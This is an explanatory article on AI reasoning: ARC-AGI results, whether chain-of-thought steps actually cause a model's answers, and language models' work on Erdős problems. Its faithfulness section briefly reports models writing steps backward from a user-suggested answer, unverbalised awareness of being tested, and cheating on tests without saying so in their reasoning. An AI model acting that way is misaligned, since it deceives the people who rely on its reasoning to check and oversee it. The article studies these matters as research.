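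Two or three examples never determine a single rule, and choosing the one a person would choose requires human habits of thought as well as logic. A model that finds an unintended rule that fits every example has done some real induction. Beger and colleagues don't call such rules incorrect, only mismatched with the abstractions people use. But a rule that fails on nearly half of the test grids falls short of general reasoning, even if we don't expect models to share human habits.

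The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule fell in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Across its runs on text puzzles, o3 found the intended rule at least once for 86% of the tasks, so it could usually find the rule but didn't do so reliably.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, looked for unreliable rules without relying on what models write about themselves. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC themes and gave each one ten test grids, because a shortcut that works on one grid will often fail on another. They tested open-weight models, which anyone can download. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

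If a model either had the rule or didn't, and never made slips, those two percentages would be about the same. If its chance of solving each grid were an independent 63%, it would solve ten in a row about 1% of the time. The actual result lies between these two cases. Some of the failures are probably copying mistakes in large grids, but others may come from rules that work on most grids and fail on the rest.

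In the same study, Mondorf and colleagues found evidence of abstraction in the models' internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, produced similar patterns of activity even when their grids and rules were quite different. A model that only matched the look of the grids would be unlikely to group them this way. The patterns grouped puzzles by operation much more than by concepts such as inside and outside, so the models had formed abstractions, though not mainly the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind.

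### Signs that models know the format

ARC puzzles have been public since 2019, and developers use them in training. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, disclosed in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI had trained the high-scoring o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so its 88% score doesn't show how it would have done on an unfamiliar format.

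Another sign came a year later, when *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's own analysis, reported that models used the correct ARC colors for the digits without being told which digit meant which color. A model can hardly infer from a grid of numbers that 3 is green, so it must have learned the code from ARC material in its training data.

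Beger and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the code affected the scores by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. On the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to 17% in one run and 13% in the other.

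The researchers suspect that models have overfitted to the digits, learning habits that work only in the familiar format. That is probably part of the explanation, but a person used to ordinary numerals would also do sums more slowly with unfamiliar ones, and digits may be easier for a language model to process than strings of punctuation. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 still solved more than four fifths as many puzzles with symbols as with digits, which would be surprising if it relied mainly on numerical tricks.

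### From still grids to games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-1, as the original test is now called, Chollet guarded against memorization by giving each puzzle a different rule and keeping 200 of the 1,000 puzzles unpublished. This stops a program from looking up the answers, but a program can still specialize in this kind of puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small neural network trained only on ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public test after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. For comparison, the best entry in the 2024 ARC contest scored about 54% on a private set. A network that can do nothing except ARC puzzles isn't a general reasoner, so a middling score is weak evidence that a language model is one.

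ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with harder puzzles designed to resist brute-force search through simple programs. Vakde's network scored only 7% on it. The contest also limits how much searching an entry can do, with a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that a search program with no neural network still scored 13% on the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

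According to ARC Prize, the winner of the first ARC-AGI-2 contest, in 2025, scored 24% on the private puzzles at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading systems. Several copies of an open-weight language model each write a short program to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, then test it. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87% on the contest's public leaderboard, running offline for twelve hours on four graphics cards. A program that relies on a shortcut can still fit all the examples, as in the example with the upper and lower shapes, so the hidden test grid is still the only check on such shortcuts.

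ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the still grids with small games. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid and a list of allowed actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorize them. The scoring also penalizes blind trial and error. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people needed the first time they played it. An agent scores 100% only if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

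At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to verify results. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The best scores since then are much higher and depend heavily on the software around the model. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other set-up, called a provider adapter, the developer's software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long.

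| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% for $26,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | no score reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal. The costs are for the whole test. The adapter was cheaper for GPT-6 Astra despite the higher score.

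These differences mean that the low scores of early 2026 were partly a result of the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play badly. But the standard set-up treats all companies alike, and a model that took better notes would be less hindered by it.

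The games are better evidence of rule-finding than a single correct grid. An agent with a wrong rule will predict the wrong result for some action, see what happens and have a chance to correct the rule. ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing something close to this. It wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This result is hard to explain as recall of particular games, since the test games were hidden, or as blind search, since wasted actions lower the score.

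A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't prove that a model can reason generally. A developer can train a model on the public games, or on thousands of similar ones, and the hidden games share their format. The model could become very good at working out the rules of small grid games without being equally good at working out rules elsewhere. The games also test whether an agent can correct a bad first guess, while Beger and colleagues measured how often the first guess was bad. Models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 may still use shortcuts when they have only a few examples and no way to test their rule.

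Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust the models, including in fields where nobody can easily check the result. Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher, thinks it is more productive "to talk about what they can do". His approach carries little risk for puzzles with known solutions, because anyone can check whether the rule produced the wrong grid. When there is no known solution to check against, a shortcut that has worked on every earlier case may go unnoticed until someone relies on it in a case where it fails.

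## Whether the steps a model writes produce its answer

Mitchell summed up the research on the steps that reasoning models write in three points for Quanta Magazine: writing the steps improves results, the text doesn't necessarily match what happens inside the model as it reaches its answer, and you can take a lot of the text out.

These points answer three separate questions that people often confuse: whether the steps help, whether their content matters, and whether they report the process truthfully. A pupil's written working in an exam shows how the answers can differ. The working may help the pupil keep track of a long sum, but it may also include attempts that had no effect on the answer, or a neat derivation that the pupil made up after copying the answer from a neighbor.

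### How much the steps help

Almost nobody disputes that writing steps raises accuracy on some tasks. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that it helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) found that without a chain of thought, leading models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person only about three minutes. If a model can do much longer tasks, the text it writes must therefore be helping.

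One reason is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, because information passes through a fixed number of layers before the next token comes out. If the model has to answer immediately, all the work must fit into those layers. If it first writes "6 × 7 = 42", the 42 becomes part of the text, and the model can use it when computing later tokens.

But extra text also gives the model more computation, regardless of its content, because each added token gets its own pass through the layers. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the meaning of the steps matters. To test whether it does, researchers have replaced the steps with meaningless text.

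### Dots instead of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used rows of dots. They trained a model with 34 million weights, tiny by current standards, to determine whether a list of short digit strings contained three whose digits, added position by position, gave sums ending in 0. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three work, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

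On problems with 12 strings of three digits, models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing on this test. With dots between the question and the answer, the model got 100% right after a fifth as many passes through the training data.

The dots have no meaning, but the model's internal activity at each dot can hold the sum of one pair of strings. A later layer can then check whether a third string brings that sum to zero. To check that the model was using the dots this way, the researchers froze everything except the last layer, retrained that layer and varied the number of dots. Accuracy rose each time they added dots and reached 98% with 60% of them.

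To learn to use the dots, a model also had to see worked examples in training whose steps could be done in any order. A model that saw only dots in training did no better than one that answered immediately. When each step in the examples depended on the one before, nearly every run failed to use the dots. This fits a theoretical limit described by Pfau and colleagues, that dots let a model do many small calculations side by side, but it has to write out results to carry out a long series in which each calculation depends on the last. Commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary tests.

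Some larger models now gain a little from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open-weight models with about 670 billion and 1 trillion parameters. On questions that require adding two remembered facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about the position of a letter, DeepSeek went from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra tokens to work on the question.

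So a model can do useful work that its text doesn't show. But these gains are only a few percentage points, on tasks with one or two hidden steps. Extra room for computation seems unlikely to explain most of the benefit of a long chain of thought on a hard problem.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group gave models steps that belonged to a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was the log of A\*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells it can reach and always explores the one with the lowest sum of distance traveled and estimated distance to go. Because A\* has exact rules, a program could check every line of the traces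 the trained models wrote.

The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze and its correct path came with the log of a search through some other maze. They also repeated the experiment with 50,000 mazes and plain-English traces on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on ordinary text. The table shows how often each model found a correct path. All the models were trained on one kind of maze. The mazes with long corridors differed somewhat from that kind, and the open caves differed greatly.

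| Training data | Small model, familiar | Small model, corridors | Small model, caves | Qwen3-8B, familiar | Qwen3-8B, corridors | Qwen3-8B, caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

The small model did as well with irrelevant traces as with correct ones, and far better than with none. The model with irrelevant traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on familiar mazes to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model with correct traces, but it still wrote no valid traces.

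This shows that steps can help even when they are meaningless, but not that meaning makes no difference when they have it. Across all kinds of maze in the paper, the small model trained on correct traces found a correct path only about 3% of the time when its trace broke a rule or disagreed with the path. The figure was about 10% for a second model, trained on cave-like mazes. This is partly because hard mazes can cause errors in both the trace and the path, but the figures are low enough to suggest that these models did depend on their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasize the correct paths that follow invalid traces, which became common on hard problems. In one test, on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, nearly half of the correct paths followed an invalid trace.

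Another result supports this. When the researchers swapped only some of the training traces, accuracy dipped, and it recovered when they swapped all of them. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A natural explanation is that a model can learn to use traces that are always right or ignore traces that are always wrong, but has trouble when they are right half the time.

Judging by the table, the Qwen3-8B results seem to differ from those of the small model, though the researchers consider them largely consistent. In Qwen3-8B, training on correct traces helped a lot in the corridors, while irrelevant traces gave no clear advantage over training on paths alone. In the caves, training on paths alone worked best. Qwen3-8B may also have seen maze problems before. Still, it is the model in the study that most resembles a commercial one, and the content of the traces affected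 its results.

### Steps that barely move the answer

Both experiments changed what models learned from. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tested each step in the chains of thought of unmodified models. They used eleven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mostly on competition mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues treated each sentence as a step. They changed its numbers by up to three, or deleted the sentence if it had none, then cut the chain off at that point and made the model answer. They measured how much the change shifted the model's confidence in its original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the sizes of the two shifts. For example, if confidence fell from 90% to 88% in the first case and from 30% to 24% in the second, the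 step would score (0.02 + 0.06)/2 = 0.04. They call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less.

By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super, which has 120 billion. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks of earlier work, including some that began with "wait".

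The measure probably understates the importance of early steps, because the model has to answer right after the step being tested. A sentence that sets up the right equation may leave confidence in the final answer near zero because the model hasn't solved the equation yet, even though everything after that sentence may depend on it. Later steps did score higher on average. The researchers acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

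Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's chains left most of its accuracy intact, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The low-scoring steps may still have been useful, because the remaining steps may have contained their results, just as a subtotal contains the result of the first half of a calculation.

A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 of its own chains with the low-scoring half removed, then gave it new problems. On one set of mathematics problems, its answers shrank by a third, from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. This is good evidence for Mitchell's point that much of the text isn't useful, but it also means that a large part of the chain was probably useful.

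### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's idea that models perform "approximate retrieval" would explain why meaningless steps can help. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasts language models with databases, which return stored data exactly. A language model instead builds a likely continuation word by word, mixing pieces of its training text, so it can produce something new but can't guarantee that it is right.

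His evidence at the time came from planning problems. GPT-4 solved about 30% of Blocks World puzzles, but did far worse when his group renamed the objects and actions. Ordinary planning software can still solve the renamed puzzles. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

He now applies the idea to reasoning models. He told Quanta Magazine that what they do lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this account the steps work like words that a person mumbles to jog their memory. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put it more formally. For a task T there may be some extra text A such that

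P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone).

Training teaches the model to write a suitable A for itself. The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a reader, so A could be a valid argument, the log of a different maze or a row of dots. The hypothesis would also explain why models have improved so quickly in mathematics and coding, where computer-marked training supplies many examples of successful steps.

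*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) supports part of this. In one set of runs, a base model solved 9.5% of a set of mathematics problems unaided, 25.1% when its answer began with "Okay", and 1.4% when it began with "Chicken". The researchers then edited the openings of the reasoning examples in the training data so that "Chicken" came before worked solutions, and trained the model again. It now solved 25.8% when its answer began with "Chicken". The word had no bearing on the mathematics, but the new training had made the model more likely to write a worked solution after it.

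However, "Chicken" doesn't contain the answers. It may lead the model to retrieve a way of writing, but the model still has to solve the problem. The other experiments are also hard to explain as retrieval alone. The dots helped with random lists of digits, which the model could hardly have looked up, and the test with fewer dots suggests that it was calculating. The small maze model found correct paths through mazes it had never seen. It may have combined fragments of other paths, but a way of combining fragments that is right more than 80% of the time begins to look like a procedure, even if it fails in caves.

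This makes approximate retrieval hard to refute. If a model fails on an unfamiliar problem, retrieval explains the failure, and if it succeeds, it may have retrieved suitable pieces. The hypothesis is a useful warning against taking the steps at face value, but no test can count against it until someone specifies what a model can't build from retrieved pieces.

### Looking inside the model

Another approach is to examine the model's computation directly. Between reading words and writing them, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret because a single unit in the network is usually involved in many unrelated things.

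In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where the researchers work. The second network uses 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One may respond to Texas, for example, and another to words that rhyme with "grab it". The researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer. Since the second network is only an imitation, they then tested these links by changing the same features in the original model.

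In the diagram for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Dallas activated Texas, and Texas together with "capital" led to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. So the model took two steps without writing either down, although the researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Although it writes one word at a time, the model also planned ahead in verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time.

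To add 36 and 59 without writing out steps, the model used two sets of features. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that it ended in 5, because the numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, wherever the next number depended on adding numbers with those endings. This is a mixture of the two accounts, because the model has memorized a fact about last digits but also uses it in text that doesn't look like addition.

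Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their diagrams also leave out much of what the model does. These cases show that a model can plan and take steps it doesn't write down, but not how often it does so.

A newer method, also from Anthropic, describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A closer match earns a higher reward, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

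They applied this to Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku, and found the planned "rabbit" again. They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", turned it back into an activation and used the difference to steer the model. It ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain false details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the text. The rhyme experiment is more convincing than the descriptions alone because the edit changed what the model wrote as the researchers predicted.

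### Whether the steps are a truthful report

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, the researchers asked how it had done so. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as people are taught in school. The tracing showed that it had used a different method. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, not from observing how it adds, so its explanation need not match its method.

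This explanation came after the answer, so it isn't evidence about a chain of thought, which comes before. But the same research also traced some written steps. In one case, described in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a user suggested an answer to a hard problem and the model worked backward from it to write steps that led to it. In another, the written steps matched the computation. A chain of thought can therefore be truthful or misleading, and reading it may not tell you which.

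The steps a model writes can also leave things out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes referred to being tested when the model had written nothing about it. These references were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use, so they probably reflect something real. Some models have cheated on tests without mentioning it in their steps.

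Reinforcement learning like DeepSeek's ignores the content of the steps, so there is no strong reason to expect it to produce truthful ones. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts it gives models an incentive to write faithful steps. Hard problems may still encourage some truthfulness. If a task needs a long series of calculations that each depend on earlier ones, the model has to put intermediate results somewhere, and its own text is the obvious place. Because the model learned to write from people, it may well write these results in a form people can follow, but the training doesn't guarantee this.

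Readers tend to trust the steps whether or not they produce the answer. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people saw a model's answers either alone or with its steps, and couldn't check the answers. Those who saw the steps were more likely to accept wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend checking the solution and ignoring the steps, which is sensible when the solution can be checked.

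Outsiders can't repeat most of these experiments on the largest commercial models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their models' weights or raw chains of thought. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone can read the chain of thought behind its unit distance result, but the company released a rewritten summary of it. Mathematicians can use the summary to check the argument, but not to determine which of the original steps the model needed.

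## Erdős's open problems: old answers found, new answers proved

Even when a company keeps its model's reasoning secret, mathematicians can ask whether a proof it publishes is correct and whether anyone had found it before. The second question has often been harder to answer for the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. He posed well over a thousand problems, some with cash prizes, scattered across his papers and letters. Language models have found forgotten solutions to some of them and produced new solutions to others, and people have repeatedly confused the two.

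### Ten problems that someone had already solved

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, went further and announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

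Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". In a post quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, he explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted his post.

Sawhney and Sellke (2025) later described the work more carefully in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, as finding published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others. At the time, Bloom's site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that were already solved. Finding these papers takes more than matching keywords, since a mathematician may solve a problem without knowing that Erdős had posed it. But the search retrieved existing results and proved nothing new.

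### The first new solutions

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, were in their early twenties when they found the first widely noticed new solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that they gave batches of problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little headway when they told it that a problem was unsolved, which is roughly what one would expect from a program trained to predict text, because pages about open problems seldom contain a proof. They therefore worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

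On Christmas morning Barreto announced that the model had solved problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. On January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Nobody could find an earlier solution. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the start-up Harmonic, to check the logic.

The solution to problem 728 was new but modest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods, and Barreto stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work. Around the same time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle found a counterexample to problem 397, but the problem turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Olympiad questions and their solutions are widely available online,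 so the model may well have seen this one in training.

### How many attempts it takes

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, set up a public wiki that records AI contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, counts the wiki's problems separately from its entries, because several entries can concern the same problem. The wiki is a good record of what people have reported, but it can't show how often models succeed or fail, because nobody knows the total number of attempts.

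Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, did count their attempts. In December 2025 their Google DeepMind-led team ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof and then checks it in ordinary language. It judged 212 of its answers potentially correct. The team could grade 200 of these. The other 12 were too ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

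Of the 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were valid proofs but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often because the problem as written left out a condition or Aletheia had misread a technical term. The other 13 solved the intended problems. For five of these, Aletheia found a published solution, and for three more it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. Only five answers seemed to be new, and three of those covered just one part of a problem.

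Even the count of five was probably too high. It had been as high as nine before the team and outside experts searched the literature further, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered number 1089, one of the problems in the "already known" group, but the paper's authors seemed unaware that they had solved it.

The team read Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscoveries and found no sign that it had copied the published solutions. But they could not rule out that the model had learned the ideas in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". They also think it plausible that people found the new solutions long ago and never bothered to publish them. The team judges that none of the five results is worth a research paper and that the right expert could easily have solved any of the problems.

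A separate DeepMind team reported in May 2026 that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. All 353 were problems that someone had already written in formal logic.

In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research group Epoch AI introduced a harder test with fixed rules. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

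Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, while it failed two to five times on each of most of the problems it never solved. At least for the two problems it solved repeatedly without failing, success depended much more on the problem than on luck.

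In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

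| Test | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, December 2025 | 700 listed as open | 4 or 5 new solutions, some partial | under 1% |
| Second DeepMind team, May 2026 | 353 in formal logic | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 chosen as hard | 2 solved | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 in many fields | about 234 fully solved | 6% |

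The problems differ too much in difficulty for the rows to form a trend. A failure rate above 90% is poor evidence that the models can't reason, since mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems or hadn't tried.

Trying many problems picks out the ones that known methods are enough to solve, so the successes are weak evidence of how a model would do on a problem someone chose in advance. The proofs are still valid, though, and guesswork very rarely produces a long argument in which every step holds. The successes therefore show that a model can find and carry out such an argument.

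### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946, and the result changed many mathematicians' minds.

For n points on a plane, u(n) is the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart. A 3 by 3 grid with one unit between neighbors has 12 such pairs, two in each row and two in each column, so u(9) is at least 12. It is larger, because the corners and center of a regular hexagon with sides one unit long already give 12 pairs with seven points, and the other two points can be placed to form more.

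A large square grid with a spacing of one unit gives about 2n pairs. Erdős saw that a grid gives many more if its spacing is smaller than the unit. In a grid with spacing 1, a point far from the edge has four others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5. Four of those 12 are in the same row or column, and the other eight are at distance 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those 12 points are one unit away.

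Larger grids contain distances that occur even more often. Erdős used the most frequent one to show that u(n) is at least n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a positive constant. Since log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra exponent c/log log n shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement can keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, so the exponent of u(n) approaches 1 as n grows.

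Mathematicians could not prove this conjecture. The best upper bound, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3), which is far above the conjectured limit. OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed d greater than zero, there are infinitely many n for which some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+d) pairs. Even if d is tiny, it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

### From a grid to number fields

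The new construction is easier to understand if we treat each point (a, b) in Erdős's grid as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored further using these numbers, which are called Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). The two factors of each prime are mirror images, so they have the same length.

We can make several points at the same distance from the origin by multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both have length √65. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 points. Each further prime that factors this way doubles the number of points.

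But each further prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be bigger. Only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 split into two mirror images like this, so the next ones after 5 and 13 are 17, 29, 37 and so on. Erdős's gain fades because these primes keep getting larger.

The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions plus some extra numbers, such as i or √2, and everything we can make from them by arithmetic. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for numbers of the form a + bi.

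In a field of higher degree, the same prime can split into more factors. Among the Gaussian integers, 17 splits into one mirror pair, 4 + i and 4 − i. If we also allow √2, then 17 = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2), and each of those factors splits again into two mirror images. One prime now gives two pairs, and so two independent choices. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime gives f pairs, so we can have as many choices as we like without using a larger prime.

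Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) simplify the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, using only the prime 101. Their version has four steps.

1. **Make many combinations.** Each pair of factors can appear in k + 1 ways, depending on how many copies of each factor we take. With f pairs, there are (k + 1)^f combinations.

2. **Turn them into numbers of length 1.** In these fields the "factors" are really objects called ideals, and a combination of ideals needn't correspond to an actual number. But the ideals fall into a limited number of classes, at most r^(2f), where r is fixed. So at least one class contains ((k + 1)/r²)^f combinations or more. Dividing two members of the same class gives an actual number, and dividing that number by its mirror image gives one whose length is exactly 1. We are free to choose k, so we can make the supply of such numbers grow as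 fast as we need when f increases.

3. **Turn the field into points.** A number in the field has f different positions on the plane, because there are f ways to read it as an ordinary complex number (ignoring mirror images). Take all the numbers, with a fixed limit on their denominators, whose f positions all lie within a fixed distance of chosen centers. Then plot only the first position of each. If we add one of the numbers of length 1 to any of these, its point moves by exactly one unit. The number has length 1 in all f positions, so the result is still inside the region or just outside it. Nearly every point well inside therefore has as many partners as there are numbers of length 1.

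4. **Count.** There are at most A^f points and, after allowing for the edges, at least B^f partners for each on average. Neither A nor B depends on f, and a large enough k makes B greater than 1. With n points, B^f is then at least n^(log B/log A). If A were 1,000 and B were 2, for instance, each point would have about n^0.1 partners. The f has canceled out, so the exponent stays the same however large n becomes.

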